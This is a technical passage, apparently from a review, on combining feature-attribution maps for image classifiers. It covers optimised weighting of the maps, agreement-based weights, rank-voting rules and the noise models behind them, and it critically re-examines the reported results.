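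The experiments also leave out the attacker in the hiring example. A company that wants to hide discrimination usually controls the model as well as the images. Rieger and Hansen note that when earlier researchers let the attacker change the network's weights, the manipulation carried over to every explanation method considered. Merging maps would probably do little against such a company, because all the member maps would be wrong in the same way.

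## Setting the weights from quality scores

AGG-Mean gives every member map the same weight, including maps known to be poor. A team could instead weight the maps by their measured quality. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed both quality criteria and a framework for aggregation in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) computed, for each image, the weights that give the merged map the best possible quality score.

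In their argument for averaging, Rieger and Hansen define error relative to a true attribution map, which nobody has. Decker and colleagues replace that map with an observable quantity, the change in the model's output when part of the image changes.

### Fitting the weights to one image

For an image with d pixels and k member maps, the method has four steps:

1. Take the absolute values of each map, divide them by the map's maximum, and stack the maps as the columns of a matrix with d rows and k columns.
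2. Draw m random perturbations. In the experiments, each one replaced a random fifth of the image with a blurred version.
3. For each perturbation, add up each map's scores inside the altered area. This sum is the fall in the output that the map predicts. Then run the model on the altered image and record the actual fall.
4. Find the weights ω₁ to ω_k with which the merged map predicts the falls best.

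If pᵢⱼ is the fall that map i predicts in trial j, and oⱼ is the observed fall, the last step is to

minimise (1/m) · Σⱼ ( Σᵢ ωᵢ pᵢⱼ − oⱼ )², with every ωᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ ωᵢ = 1

The fit minimises the merged map's infidelity, estimated from m trials. Without the two constraints, it would be an ordinary linear regression. The constraints keep each pixel's merged score between its lowest and highest member scores, so the merged map can't show evidence that is absent from every member map.

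Because the weights add up to 1, the merged map's error in a trial is the weighted sum of the members' errors, eᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ − oⱼ. The objective can therefore be written as

ωᵀGω, with Gᵢₗ = (1/m) · Σⱼ eᵢⱼ eₗⱼ

Minimising an expression of this kind under linear constraints is a quadratic programme. This one is convex, so a standard solver can't get stuck in a local optimum. The solving step is very fast because the matrix G has only k rows and columns.

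The normalised gradient and occlusion maps from the four-region example show how to set the weights from quality scores. Suppose that removing regions A and B lowers the output by 0.8, removing A and C lowers it by 0.6, and removing B and C lowers it by 0.5.

| Regions removed | Observed fall | Gradient map | Occlusion map | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
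| A and C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Summed squared error | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

With weight w on the gradient map and 1 − w on the occlusion map, the summed error is 0.05 − 0.18 · w(1 − w). It is lowest at w = ½, where it equals 0.005, a tenth of either map's error. The improvement is this large because one map's predictions are too high where the other's are too low.

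The CAM from the same example predicts 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, so its summed error is also 0.005, and it needs only one pass. With all three maps, the best weights are 1/9 for the gradient, 2/9 for occlusion and 2/3 for the CAM, which reduce the error to 0.0033. A plain average of the three has an error of 0.0039, so optimising the weights helps much less here than adding a good map.

The scale and sign of the scores matter more on real images. A fifth of a 224 × 224 image contains about 10,000 pixels, and the sum of 10,000 scores between 0 and 1 is usually far larger than any fall in the output. Decker and colleagues adopt a further normalisation from earlier code for computing infidelity, which presumably corrects for this. A map of absolute values can also predict only falls in the output. If a region counted against the class, removing it raises the output, and every member is wrong in the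 same direction whatever its weight.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem expresses the merged map's infidelity in terms of its members:

INFD(φ^ω) = Σᵢ ωᵢ · INFD(φⁱ) − E[ Σᵢ ωᵢ · ( Iᵀ(φⁱ − φ^ω) )² ]

Here φⁱ is a member map, φ^ω is the merged map and I marks the altered area. The last term measures diversity, which is how far the members' predictions lie from the merged map's prediction. In the two-map example, each member differs from the average by 0.15 in two of the three trials, which gives 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. Subtracting this from the members' mean error of 0.05 leaves 0.005.

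This is the decomposition behind plain averaging with weights added, so it too guarantees only that the merged map improves on the members' weighted mean quality. If the weights are optimised, the merged map is also at least as good as the best member on the perturbations used to fit them, because the permitted solutions include giving that member all the weight.

The fitted weights may be wrong for new perturbations. If the team had observed only the removal of A and B, it would have given the gradient map a weight of ⅓, because the merged map then predicts exactly 0.8. Over all three trials, however, those weights give a summed error of 0.010, twice the minimum.

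The second theorem limits this risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the infidelity of the fitted weights exceeds the lowest achievable value by no more than

C · √( 4 · ln(16k/δ) / m )

Quadrupling the number of trials halves the bound, while going from 7 to 14 members raises it by only about 4%. But the constant C is at least five times the largest squared error that any member can make in a single trial. With 7 members, 50 trials and δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 3.9 times that largest squared error, although the true gap can never exceed the error itself. With fewer than 772 trials, the bound rules nothing out. The theorem therefore describes how the risk shrinks with more trials, but experiments are needed to show whether 50 are enough.

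### The choice of perturbations

Infidelity depends on which changes to the image a team tries, and this choice can decide in advance which member gets the most weight. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proved that several common methods have the lowest possible infidelity for some kind of perturbation. For tiny changes to one pixel at a time, the plain gradient is optimal. For setting single pixels to zero, it is occlusion, and for a particular distribution of random subsets, it is the Shapley value. (The last two hold after multiplying the optimal map by the input.)

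The trials have to differ from the perturbations that produced the members. If occlusion is one of the members, reusing its 484 forward passes as trials would save passes, since each has already produced an observed change, but the occlusion map would predict those changes exactly and receive all the weight.

Using moderately different perturbations for fitting and testing seems to do little harm. Decker and colleagues fitted weights for a ResNet-18 by blurring areas of the image, then tested the maps by setting pixels to zero or to the image's mean. The merged map had lower infidelity (2.82 and 2.78) than the best single methods (3.14 and 3.10). But all three perturbations hide random parts of the image, so the experiment did not test very different ones.

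Instead of merging maps to reduce infidelity, one could solve directly for the map that minimises it. Yeh and colleagues derive a formula for this map. On ImageNet, with random squares removed, it had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for guided backpropagation and 0.23 to 0.25 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients with or without smoothing, but it was also the least stable map in the comparison. Solving for it also requires estimating tens of thousands of pixel scores, and 50 trials are too few for that, whereas merging seven maps requires fitting only seven weights.

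Yeh and colleagues tested whether maps with low infidelity also help people. They put a picture of a bird or frog in one half of an image and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people had to tell from a map which half a model used. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. However, the perturbations removed exactly one half or the other, so the map that minimised infidelity had been optimised for the question the participants had to answer.

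### Stability as a second goal

A team can fit the weights for stability in the same way. Decker and colleagues add slight noise εⱼ to the image, compute every member map again, and minimise the average squared change in the merged map:

(1/m) · Σⱼ ‖ φ^ω(x) − φ^ω(x + εⱼ) ‖²

Setting the weights from quality scores is again a quadratic programme. The merged map is at least as stable as its members are on average, using the same weights, and the gain is largest when noise moves the members' attribution scores in different directions.

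One objection to stability weights is that a map which ignores the input is perfectly stable. If a team added a member that gives each of the four regions 0.25 for every image, that member would get all the weight. Yeh and colleagues also object that some models react sharply to small changes in the input, and a faithful map of such a model should change too.

They therefore recommend lowering sensitivity only if infidelity also falls, as it can with smoothing. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad cut the gradient map's maximum sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 and its infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24. Decker and colleagues apply the same idea to weights by minimising the sum of infidelity and average sensitivity. They first divide each criterion's matrix by its overall size, so that neither dominates because of its units. The constant map does badly on infidelity. Its summed error in the three trials above is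 0.10, twice that of the gradient or occlusion map, and fitting the weights for faithfulness alone would give it a weight of zero.

The randomisation test doesn't fit the framework, although the paper presents it as one of several other criteria that do. The test gives better scores to maps that change when the network's weights are randomised, so the squared change enters with a minus sign, which reverses the inequality. Averaging can only shrink the change relative to the members' weighted mean, so optimising for this criterion alone would always select a single member.

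### Results on ImageNet and medical images

Decker and colleagues tested the method on 500 random ImageNet images. For each image, they used 50 perturbations to fit the weights and 200 new ones to evaluate them. They measured stability on five networks and faithfulness on five, combining seven member methods in each test. The stability test used only gradient-based methods, while the faithfulness test also included three CAM variants. The table shows one network from each test.

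| Map | Average sensitivity on VGG16 ↓ | Infidelity on DenseNet121 ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.515 (guided backpropagation) | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) |
| AGG-Mean | 0.596 | 2.661 |
| AGG-Var | 0.582 | 2.675 |
| Weights fitted for stability | 0.424 | 2.678 |
| Weights fitted for faithfulness | 0.644 | 2.390 |
| Weights fitted for both | 0.456 | 2.514 |

The plain average did worse than the best single method in both columns. It did worse on infidelity for all five networks and on average sensitivity for four of them. When the weights were fitted for a given goal, the weighted average did better on that goal than every individual method, on every network. Its sensitivity on VGG16 was 18% lower than that of guided backpropagation, and its infidelity on DenseNet121 was 8% lower than that of SmoothGrad.

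Weights fitted for only one goal, faithfulness or stability, can do poorly on the other. On VGG16, the faithfulness weights produced a less stable map than the plain average or guided backpropagation. On DenseNet121, the stability weights gave a higher infidelity than either SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM alone. Weights fitted for both goals did slightly worse on each than weights fitted for that goal alone, but they beat every individual method on average sensitivity and infidelity in the ImageNet tests.

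This did not always hold in tests of a ResNet-18 on four other datasets. On the skin images of DermaMNIST, VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, was more stable than the map fitted for both goals (0.390 against 0.411). On the blood-cell images of BloodMNIST, the plain gradient had lower infidelity than the fitted map (11.60 against 11.80).

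The stability results deserve some caution because guided backpropagation, the most stable single method on three of the five ImageNet networks, fails the parameter randomisation test. A map that mostly traces edges changes little under slight noise, so weights fitted for stability are likely to favour it. The combined objective reduces this tendency only to the extent that infidelity penalises such a map.

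A deletion test on the ResNet-18 gave a different order. It removed the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of pixels, filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels with some noise, and recorded how far the model's confidence fell:

| Map | Average fall in confidence ↑ |
|---|---|
| Weights fitted for stability | 10.37 |
| Weights fitted for both | 10.25 |
| VarGrad | 9.84 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9.77 |
| AGG-Mean | 9.57 |
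| Weights fitted for faithfulness | 9.50 |

The faithfulness weights did no better than the plain average, and two single methods beat both. The deletion test doesn't use the size of the scores, so a better infidelity score may not improve the deletion result. The weights for both goals did well on both tests, which makes them a better default than weights for faithfulness alone.

### Weights that vary from image to image

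The best weights differed greatly between images, and for many methods they covered almost the entire range from 0 to 1. The methods that received the most weight also differed between networks. Sometimes the optimiser combined maps that highlighted different relevant parts of an object. In other cases it gave zero weight to maps that had visibly failed.

Decker and colleagues take this variation as evidence that no single method explains every prediction well. But some of it may arise because both sets of members contained closely related methods, such as Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. If two members are nearly identical, shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the merged map, so small differences between trials can change their weights a lot.

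A more controlled experiment suggests that the weights do respond to the image. The researchers merged six versions of LIME, combining two ways of dividing the image into segments with three strengths of the penalty that removes weak segments. They used 200 images in which the object filled less than 20% of the frame and 200 in which it filled more than 60%. On both networks tested, the versions with a stronger penalty received significantly more weight when the object was small. This is desirable because a small object should involve few segments.

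Variable weights can make the merged map less stable. The objective holds the weights fixed while noise changes the image, but a user who repeats the whole procedure on a slightly different image gets new weights. If two members disagree and their weights move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the merged map changes even when neither member does.

### How many members, and at what cost

Adding more methods to the merged map helps at first. Decker and colleagues used 100 images and a ResNet-18, and added methods in a fixed order: DeepLIFT, VarGrad, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and the plain gradient.

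| Number of members | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity, stability weights ↓ | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Infidelity, faithfulness weights ↓ | 2.69 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

Most of the gain came with the third member, guided backpropagation, and the last two added no visible gain. If each method that needs noisy copies or steps uses 50 of them, the first three members take 52 passes and all seven take 154. Stopping at three could therefore save about two-thirds of the passes for a very small loss. The largest gain might have come at a different point if the members had been added in another order, so the result doesn't show that three members are enough in general.

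Mixing families of methods also helped a little. A set of three gradient-based methods had an infidelity of 2.82 and an average sensitivity of 0.65, compared with 2.92 and 0.49 for three perturbation-based methods and 2.76 and 0.46 for all six together. The mixed set was twice as large as the others, so some of its advantage may be due to size rather than diversity. For a team that already has the gradient-based maps, adding the perturbation-based ones takes hundreds or thousands of extra passes and reduces infidelity by only 2%.

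The cost of fitting the weights depends mainly on the goal. For faithfulness, the model runs once on each altered image, and the same outputs serve all the members, so 50 trials take 50 forward passes however many maps there are. For stability, every member map has to be computed again for every noisy image. If the members need Σcⱼ passes together, the total is

- faithfulness: Σcⱼ + m
- stability: (m + 1) · Σcⱼ

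The totals below are for the earlier merger of a plain gradient, Grad-CAM and 50-step Integrated Gradients, with 50 trials to fit the weights and each backward pass counted as one more forward pass:

| Map | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the three | 104 |
| Faithfulness weights | 154 |
| Stability weights | 5,304 |
| RISE alone | 4,000 |

With stability weights, merging low-compute maps takes more computation than running RISE. Adding RISE to the merged maps would require another 200,000 forward passes for the noisy images.

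Measured times show the same gap. On an Nvidia RTX A5000 graphics processor with seven members, fitting faithfulness weights took 0.75 seconds per image on a ResNet-18 and 1.49 on DenseNet121. Fitting stability weights took 7.54 and 37.22 seconds on the same networks, and fitting weights for both goals took about the sum of the two times. Decker and colleagues consider this added time minor given the better scores. That is reasonable for a single critical decision, but for an archive of 10,000 images on DenseNet121, stability weights would take more than four days and faithfulness weights about four hours.

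A team could reduce computation by fitting one set of weights on a few dozen images and using it for all later ones. Decker and colleagues do not report testing fixed weights, and the variation between images suggests that they would lose part of the benefit.

### Autoweighted and AGREE

Weights can also be set without a quadratic programme. *MESD* (2026) proposes a measure of whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. It merges explanations using non-negative weights that add up to 1, which users can set by hand or optimise. Other researchers score each member separately and use the scores as weights.

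Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, proposed the method that later work calls Autoweighted. Each member gets an ensemble score, a weighted sum of several quality measures, and the merged map is

φ = Σₑ ESₑ · γₑ · φᵉ / Σₑ ESₑ

where γₑ divides a map by its largest absolute value. They applied it to networks that classify facial expressions, with LIME, SHAP and Anchors as members. Anchors only marks superpixels as crucial or not, so its maps contain nothing but ones and zeros. The score gave equal weight to two measures. Stability is the average similarity between a map and the maps of neighbouring images, and consistency is its average similarity to maps of the same image from independently trained models.

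Similarity is 1 minus the mean absolute difference between two maps, so it can be high even when the maps agree on no relevant region. Suppose an image has 100 superpixels, and one map gives a score of 1 to five of them while another gives 1 to five different ones. Their similarity is 0.90 because both maps give zero to the other 90 superpixels. Bobek and colleagues noticed that their scores varied little for this reason. If two members have scores between 0.8 and 1, their weights must lie between 0.44 and 0.56, so the merged map is close to a plain average. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues give the same explanation for why Autoweighted performed much like their simple mean.

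Consistency is also a questionable goal. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that it describes the models more than the explanation method. Ayhan and colleagues found that equally accurate networks responded to different lesions, so a faithful method should give different maps for those networks. Rewarding consistency penalises a faithful method and favours one that ignores the parameters. Measuring consistency also requires several trained models, which a user of a single public model doesn't have.

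Scoring maps one at a time does not account for how their errors combine. In the three-map example, weighting each map by the inverse of its own error gives the CAM ten-twelfths of the weight and a merged error of 0.0043. The plain average has a lower error, 0.0039, because the gradient and occlusion maps have opposite errors that partly cancel each other and some of the CAM's error. The quadratic programme includes this effect through the products of errors in G.

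Bobek and colleagues point out that merging stable explanation methods can still give an unstable result when each image gets its own weights. In a small test with LIME and SHAP, putting most of the weight on stability improved only some of the explanations compared with SHAP alone, and overall stability stayed the same or got worse.

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) uses agreement between explainers instead of quality. It turns each explanation into a ranking of features and measures how well each pair of explainers agrees, for instance by the overlap of their top features or by whether both treat the same other cases as similar. An explainer's average agreement with the others becomes its confidence, which is meant to weight its ranking in the merged one. As printed, the formula multiplies each ranking by the sum of all the confidences and divides by the same sum, which leaves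 a plain average. Presumably each ranking should be multiplied by its own explainer's confidence.

Weighting maps by agreement gives duplicates extra weight. In the four-region example, the rank correlations are 0.8 between gradient and CAM, 0.6 between occlusion and CAM, and 0 between gradient and occlusion. Using these to measure agreement gives weights of 29% for the gradient, 21% for occlusion and 50% for the CAM. Adding a second copy of the gradient map raises the gradient's combined weight to 56% and lowers occlusion's to 9%, although the copy adds no new evidence.

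Pirie (2025), in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, gives a different reason for changing the method, arguing that agreement captures robustness only indirectly. The revised AGREE weights explainers by how steadily their explanations change as the input does. Random noise can produce inputs unlike any real data, so the revised method moves the case being explained towards a real case of the same class near the boundary with another class. It then compares how fast the input and the explanation change along the way. In a test with 50 cases and 100 altered versions of each, this produced more realistic inputs than noise did.

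Pirie also compared the infidelity of four ways of merging: the robustness-weighted average, the plain mean, the median, and choosing the most robust explanation. The weighted average and the plain mean did best and performed similarly when the explainers had equal robustness scores. The plain mean is then the better choice because it needs no altered inputs or extra passes.

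## Voting on the rank order of image regions

Like AGREE, several mergers work with rankings instead of scores. They borrow their rules from elections, treating the image regions as candidates and each member map as a ballot that ranks them from most to least important. Rescaling a map, standardising it or applying any other transformation that preserves the order doesn't change its ballot, so an occlusion map with scores up to 5 can't outweigh a gradient map with scores up to 0.008.

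### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking discards the size of the differences between regions' scores. In the normalised occlusion map of the four-region example, B scores 0.10 higher than A, and A scores 0.30 higher than D, but the ranking counts each difference as one place. This affects sparse maps most because a ranking, like the normal-distribution scaling of Tětková and colleagues, spreads out noise as widely as real evidence.

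Ranking by absolute value also loses the sign. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives an example of four features with scores of 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The second feature ranks first by absolute value. Another map could give it a score of +0.9 and also rank it first. Both ballots would then put it first, even though it is evidence against the class in one map and for the class in the other. Ranking by signed score would instead put the second feature last, below features that hardly matter.

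One remedy is to check the signs separately. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* merges DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP by absolute rank and adds a penalty that depends on how many methods differ on a feature's sign.

### Four voting rules

**Borda count** gives each region points for its place on each ballot. With d regions, the first-place region gets d − 1 points and the last-place region gets none.

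| Region | Gradient | Occlusion | CAM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The merged order is A, B, C, D, the same as for the mean of the normalised maps. Borda is a kind of average, since sorting regions by total points gives the same order as sorting them by mean rank.

**Reciprocal rank fusion** gives more weight to the top of each ballot. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced it to combine the results of search engines. If map j puts region i in place rᵢⱼ, the region's score is

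RRFᵢ = Σⱼ 1 / (k + rᵢⱼ)

Reciprocal rank fusion scores each patch by adding up 1/(k + rank) across the maps, with k set to 60 after a pilot study in which the exact value made little difference. Suppose two maps rank 256 patches. Patch P comes 1st on one map and 200th on the other, while patch Q comes 100th on both. Borda, which gives a patch one point for every patch ranked below it, puts Q narrowly ahead, by 312 points to 311. Reciprocal rank fusion puts P well ahead, by 0.020 to 0.013, because a patch can score well with only one very high rank. This helps a user find the few most important patches, but it also lets one bad map promote the wrong patch.

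**Kemeny–Young** chooses the order that reverses the fewest pairs of regions, summed over all ballots. In the four-region example, the order A, B, C, D reverses one pair from the gradient map, two from occlusion and none from the CAM, and this total of three is the lowest among the 24 possible orders. Bhatt and colleagues show how this rule relates to averaging. The mean minimises the total squared distance to the member maps, just as the Kemeny–Young ranking minimises the total number of reversed pairs.

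**The Schulze method** compares regions two at a time and then resolves any circular majorities. Suppose nine maps rank A above B by 7 to 2, B above C by 6 to 3, and C above A by 5 to 4. These majorities form a circle, with margins of 5, 3 and 1. For each pair of regions, the method compares the strongest path of wins in each direction, where a path is only as strong as its smallest margin. The path from A through B to C has a strength of 3, while the strongest path from C to A has a strength of 1, so A ranks above C. The same comparison for the other pairs gives the order A, B, C.

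None of these rules solves the problem of near-identical methods. If a team adds two copies of the gradient map to the four-region example, three of the five ballots rank the regions A, C, B, D, and both Kemeny–Young and Schulze return that order. Borda still keeps B ahead of C, but only by 8 points to 7. The Schulze method has a property called clone independence, which *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2021) describes as protection against similar candidates. In a merger of maps, the candidates are regions and the voters are methods, so the property doesn't protect against similar methods.

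### The cost of counting the votes

The rules differ greatly in how fast their computation grows with the number of regions. The examples in the table assume ten maps of a 224 × 224 image, divided either into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels or into single pixels.

| Rule | Steps for J maps and d regions | 256 patches | 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, reciprocal rank fusion | J · d, after sorting | 2,560 | about 500,000 |
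| Schulze | J · d² + d³ | about 17 million | about 126 trillion |
| Kemeny–Young, by trying every order | d! | about 10⁵⁰⁷ | out of reach |

The Schulze method takes far less computation than a single pass through an image network when it ranks patches, but far more when it ranks pixels. A faster algorithm, presented in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, 2024), needs only about d² · log d steps, but it finds only the winning candidate, and an attribution map needs the whole order. According to Sornat and colleagues, the best known algorithm for the whole order takes about d²·⁶⁹ steps, but the fast matrix multiplication it relies on can be impractical.

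Finding the Kemeny–Young order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of regions grows. *What are the best systems?* (2022), which ranks language-processing systems across many tasks, therefore uses Borda instead. The Borda order disagrees with the ballots at most five times as often as the Kemeny–Young order does.

### The noise model behind the vote

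The mathematical case for voting assumes that a true order π* exists and that every ballot π is a noisy copy of it. In the Mallows model, a ballot becomes exponentially less likely the further it lies from the truth:

P(π | π*) ∝ exp(−γ · d(π, π*))

Here d is a distance between rankings, and a larger γ means less noise. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, describe the version in which d counts reversed pairs. A voter compares every pair of candidates, gets each comparison right with the same probability p above ½, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. With p = ⅔, each additional reversed pair makes a ballot half as likely. If A, B, C, D were the true order, the CAM's ballot would be twice as likely as the gradient's and four times as likely as occlusion's.

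Under this model, the Kemeny–Young order is the most likely true order given the ballots. Borda is optimal under a different noise model. According to *MSmix* (2024), sorting by average rank gives the most likely true order if d is the sum of squared differences in rank. The Schulze method returns the true order if, for each pair, a majority of ballots has the right order. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the number of votes needed by any rule with this property grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Cormack and colleagues report good results for reciprocal rank fusion in search experiments but offer no such theorem.

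All of these guarantees require independent ballots, but attribution maps of the same model are not independent. The guarantees also assume that every voter has the same γ, so methods differ in reliability only by chance. Like the decomposition for averages, they assume that a true answer exists.

### Voting on maps from ten methods

Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, presented at the neural-network conference ESANN in April 2026, tested whether voting works better when the maps fit the noise model. They used two networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and four datasets: ImageNet and three medical collections, with images of blood cells, skin lesions and breast ultrasound. For every image they computed maps with ten methods:

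- gradient-based: plain gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP (which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines)
- perturbation-based: occlusion and feature ablation

The team divided each image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and ranked the patches by their average absolute attribution. The goal was to find the 20 most important patches, which cover about 8% of a 224 × 224 image. Because the ranking uses absolute values, a patch that counts strongly against the class can be among the 20.

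Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are not independent, but argue that this matters little in practice. In one experiment, they trained separate networks on separate parts of a dataset and merged their maps. The results did not differ meaningfully from those of networks trained on the same data, although the paper omits the figures for lack of space. This comparison tests only the dependence caused by shared training data. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input can still produce nearly identical maps, whatever data the network was trained on.

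The main experiment compared naive voting, which uses all ten maps, with selective voting, which uses only the n best methods. Here n is the smallest number for which the maps fit the noise model. To check the fit, Xu and colleagues merge the selected maps, measure how far each map's ranking is from the merged ranking, and collect these distances over many images. They then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the observed distribution and a theoretical one. For example, if four distances are 1, 2, 3 and 10, an exponential distribution with the same mean, 4, predicts that 53% of distances are 3 or less, but the observed share is 75%. This gap of 0.22 is the largest for these data, and the test rejects the exponential distribution if the gap is too large for the number of observations.

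The printed table shows ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on the skin images of DermaMNIST, two of the eight combinations of network and dataset. To measure fidelity and consistency, the team replaced the top 20 patches with the dataset's mean. Fidelity concerns the network's accuracy afterwards, and consistency concerns whether its predictions stay the same. The table marks lower values as better for both.

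| Merger | ImageNet fidelity ↓ | ImageNet consistency ↓ | Skin fidelity ↓ | Skin consistency ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average, all maps | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all maps | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, selected maps | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all maps | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, selected maps | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
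| Schulze, all maps | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, selected maps | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young, all maps | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny–Young, selected maps | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Every vote on selected maps beat the best single method in fidelity on ImageNet, but no vote on all ten maps did. Xu and colleagues conclude that voting consistently improves on the best single explanation when the maps satisfy the noise model.

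The paper's own table contradicts the word "consistently". On ImageNet consistency, the best single method scored 0.34, which is better than the best vote's 0.37. The table also has two scores for masking the rest of the image instead of the top patches, and six for how much fidelity and consistency change when the image contains noise. Across all ten measures and both datasets, the four votes on selected maps were better than the best single method in 39 of 80 comparisons, worse in 26 and tied in 15. On the skin images with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), fidelity changed by 0.033 for the best single method and by 0.066 to 0.099 for the selected votes.

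### The definitions and the arrows

The paper's definitions do not match the arrows in its table. It defines fidelity as the decrease in performance after masking and consistency as the percentage of predictions that change. If masking the top patches greatly reduces performance and changes many predictions, the map has found important patches, so higher values should be better for both.

The arrows make sense if the numbers instead give the accuracy the network still reaches after masking and the share of predictions that stay the same. A good map should then score low when its top patches are masked and high when only the other patches are, as the arrows indicate. The name "consistency" also fits a share of unchanged predictions better than a share of changed ones. The definitions are therefore probably wrong and the arrows right. If the reverse were true, the conclusion would also reverse,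 because selecting maps would have worsened 15 of the votes' 16 scores in the table above.

### Selection or voting

Selecting maps had a much larger effect than voting on them. With all ten maps, switching from the simple average to a vote changed ImageNet fidelity by at most 0.02, and the Schulze method did worse than the average. Selecting maps improved fidelity for the four voting rules by 0.03 to 0.08, after which they scored within 0.02 of one another.

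A simple average of the selected maps would show whether voting contributes anything, but the printed table doesn't include one. The average of all maps may also be a weak baseline, since the paper doesn't say whether the researchers normalised the maps first. The paper refers readers to a public code repository for the complete results.

To show that the noise model matters, the experiment would also have to compare the selected set with other sets of top methods whose maps don't fit the model's exponential distribution. Keeping the best few methods removes bad maps whether or not the remaining maps fit that distribution, and Mahlau and Nolde got their best deletion score by averaging just two methods, without testing the fit. Xu and colleagues state that votes begin to win precisely when the maps fit the model, but they give no table or graph of the results for different values of n. They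 also don't say how they ranked the methods, or whether they used the test images to do so. If they did, the selected votes benefit from hindsight, though so does the best single method.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the maps resemble noisy copies of a true order. The researchers note that the true order is unknown, so they substitute the result of the vote. But a merged ranking is chosen to be close to the rankings it combines. In the four-region example, the gradient, occlusion and CAM ballots differ from the Kemeny–Young order by 1, 2 and 0 reversed pairs. If the occlusion map gave the true order, the distances would be 3, 0 and 2. Several methods that highlight the same image edges would also produce small distances, even if their maps reflected little about the network.

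There may be a further problem with the shape of the distribution. In the Mallows model, the probability of each single ranking falls exponentially with distance, but the number of rankings at each distance does not stay constant. *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (2019) describes the model as giving equal probability to all rankings at the same distance, and *Spherically Symmetric Random Permutations* (2016) explains how to count the rankings with a given number of reversed pairs. For four regions and p = ⅔, the distances have these probabilities:

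| Reversed pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rankings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of this distance | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

One reversed pair is more likely than none, so the distances do not follow an exponential curve. With 256 patches, 32,639 rankings have two reversed pairs, so at the same noise level a distance of two is about 8,000 times as likely as a distance of zero. If the researchers compared the distances directly with an exponential distribution, as their description suggests, maps that fit the Mallows model perfectly could fail the test.

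Selecting a subset of methods could still save passes on later images, hundreds or more per image if it drops both occlusion and feature ablation. The printed results don't give n or name the selected methods, so we can't tell how many of the passes needed for all ten methods a user could avoid.

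## Trained combiners and fusion of class activation maps

A trained combiner learns from examples how to merge the member maps, whereas averaging and voting apply a fixed rule. *Ensemble Image Explainable AI (XAI) Algorithm for Severe Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Zou, Goh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work calls SupervisedXAI. It uses kernel ridge regression, which makes predictions from the similarity between a new example and old ones. *CNN-based explanation ensembling for dataset, representation and explanations evaluation* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Longo and Biecek, 2024) replaced the regression with a convolutional network. Both combiners learn from masks in which a person has marked the object in each training image. *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Borisov, Meier and colleagues, 2021) used a small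 probabilistic network that needs no masks.

| Combiner | Input | Training target | Output | Cost of training | Cost per new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | All maps of an image, as one row of numbers | Human masks | Map of the object | Member maps and masks for every training image, plus one fit | Member maps, plus a comparison with each training image |
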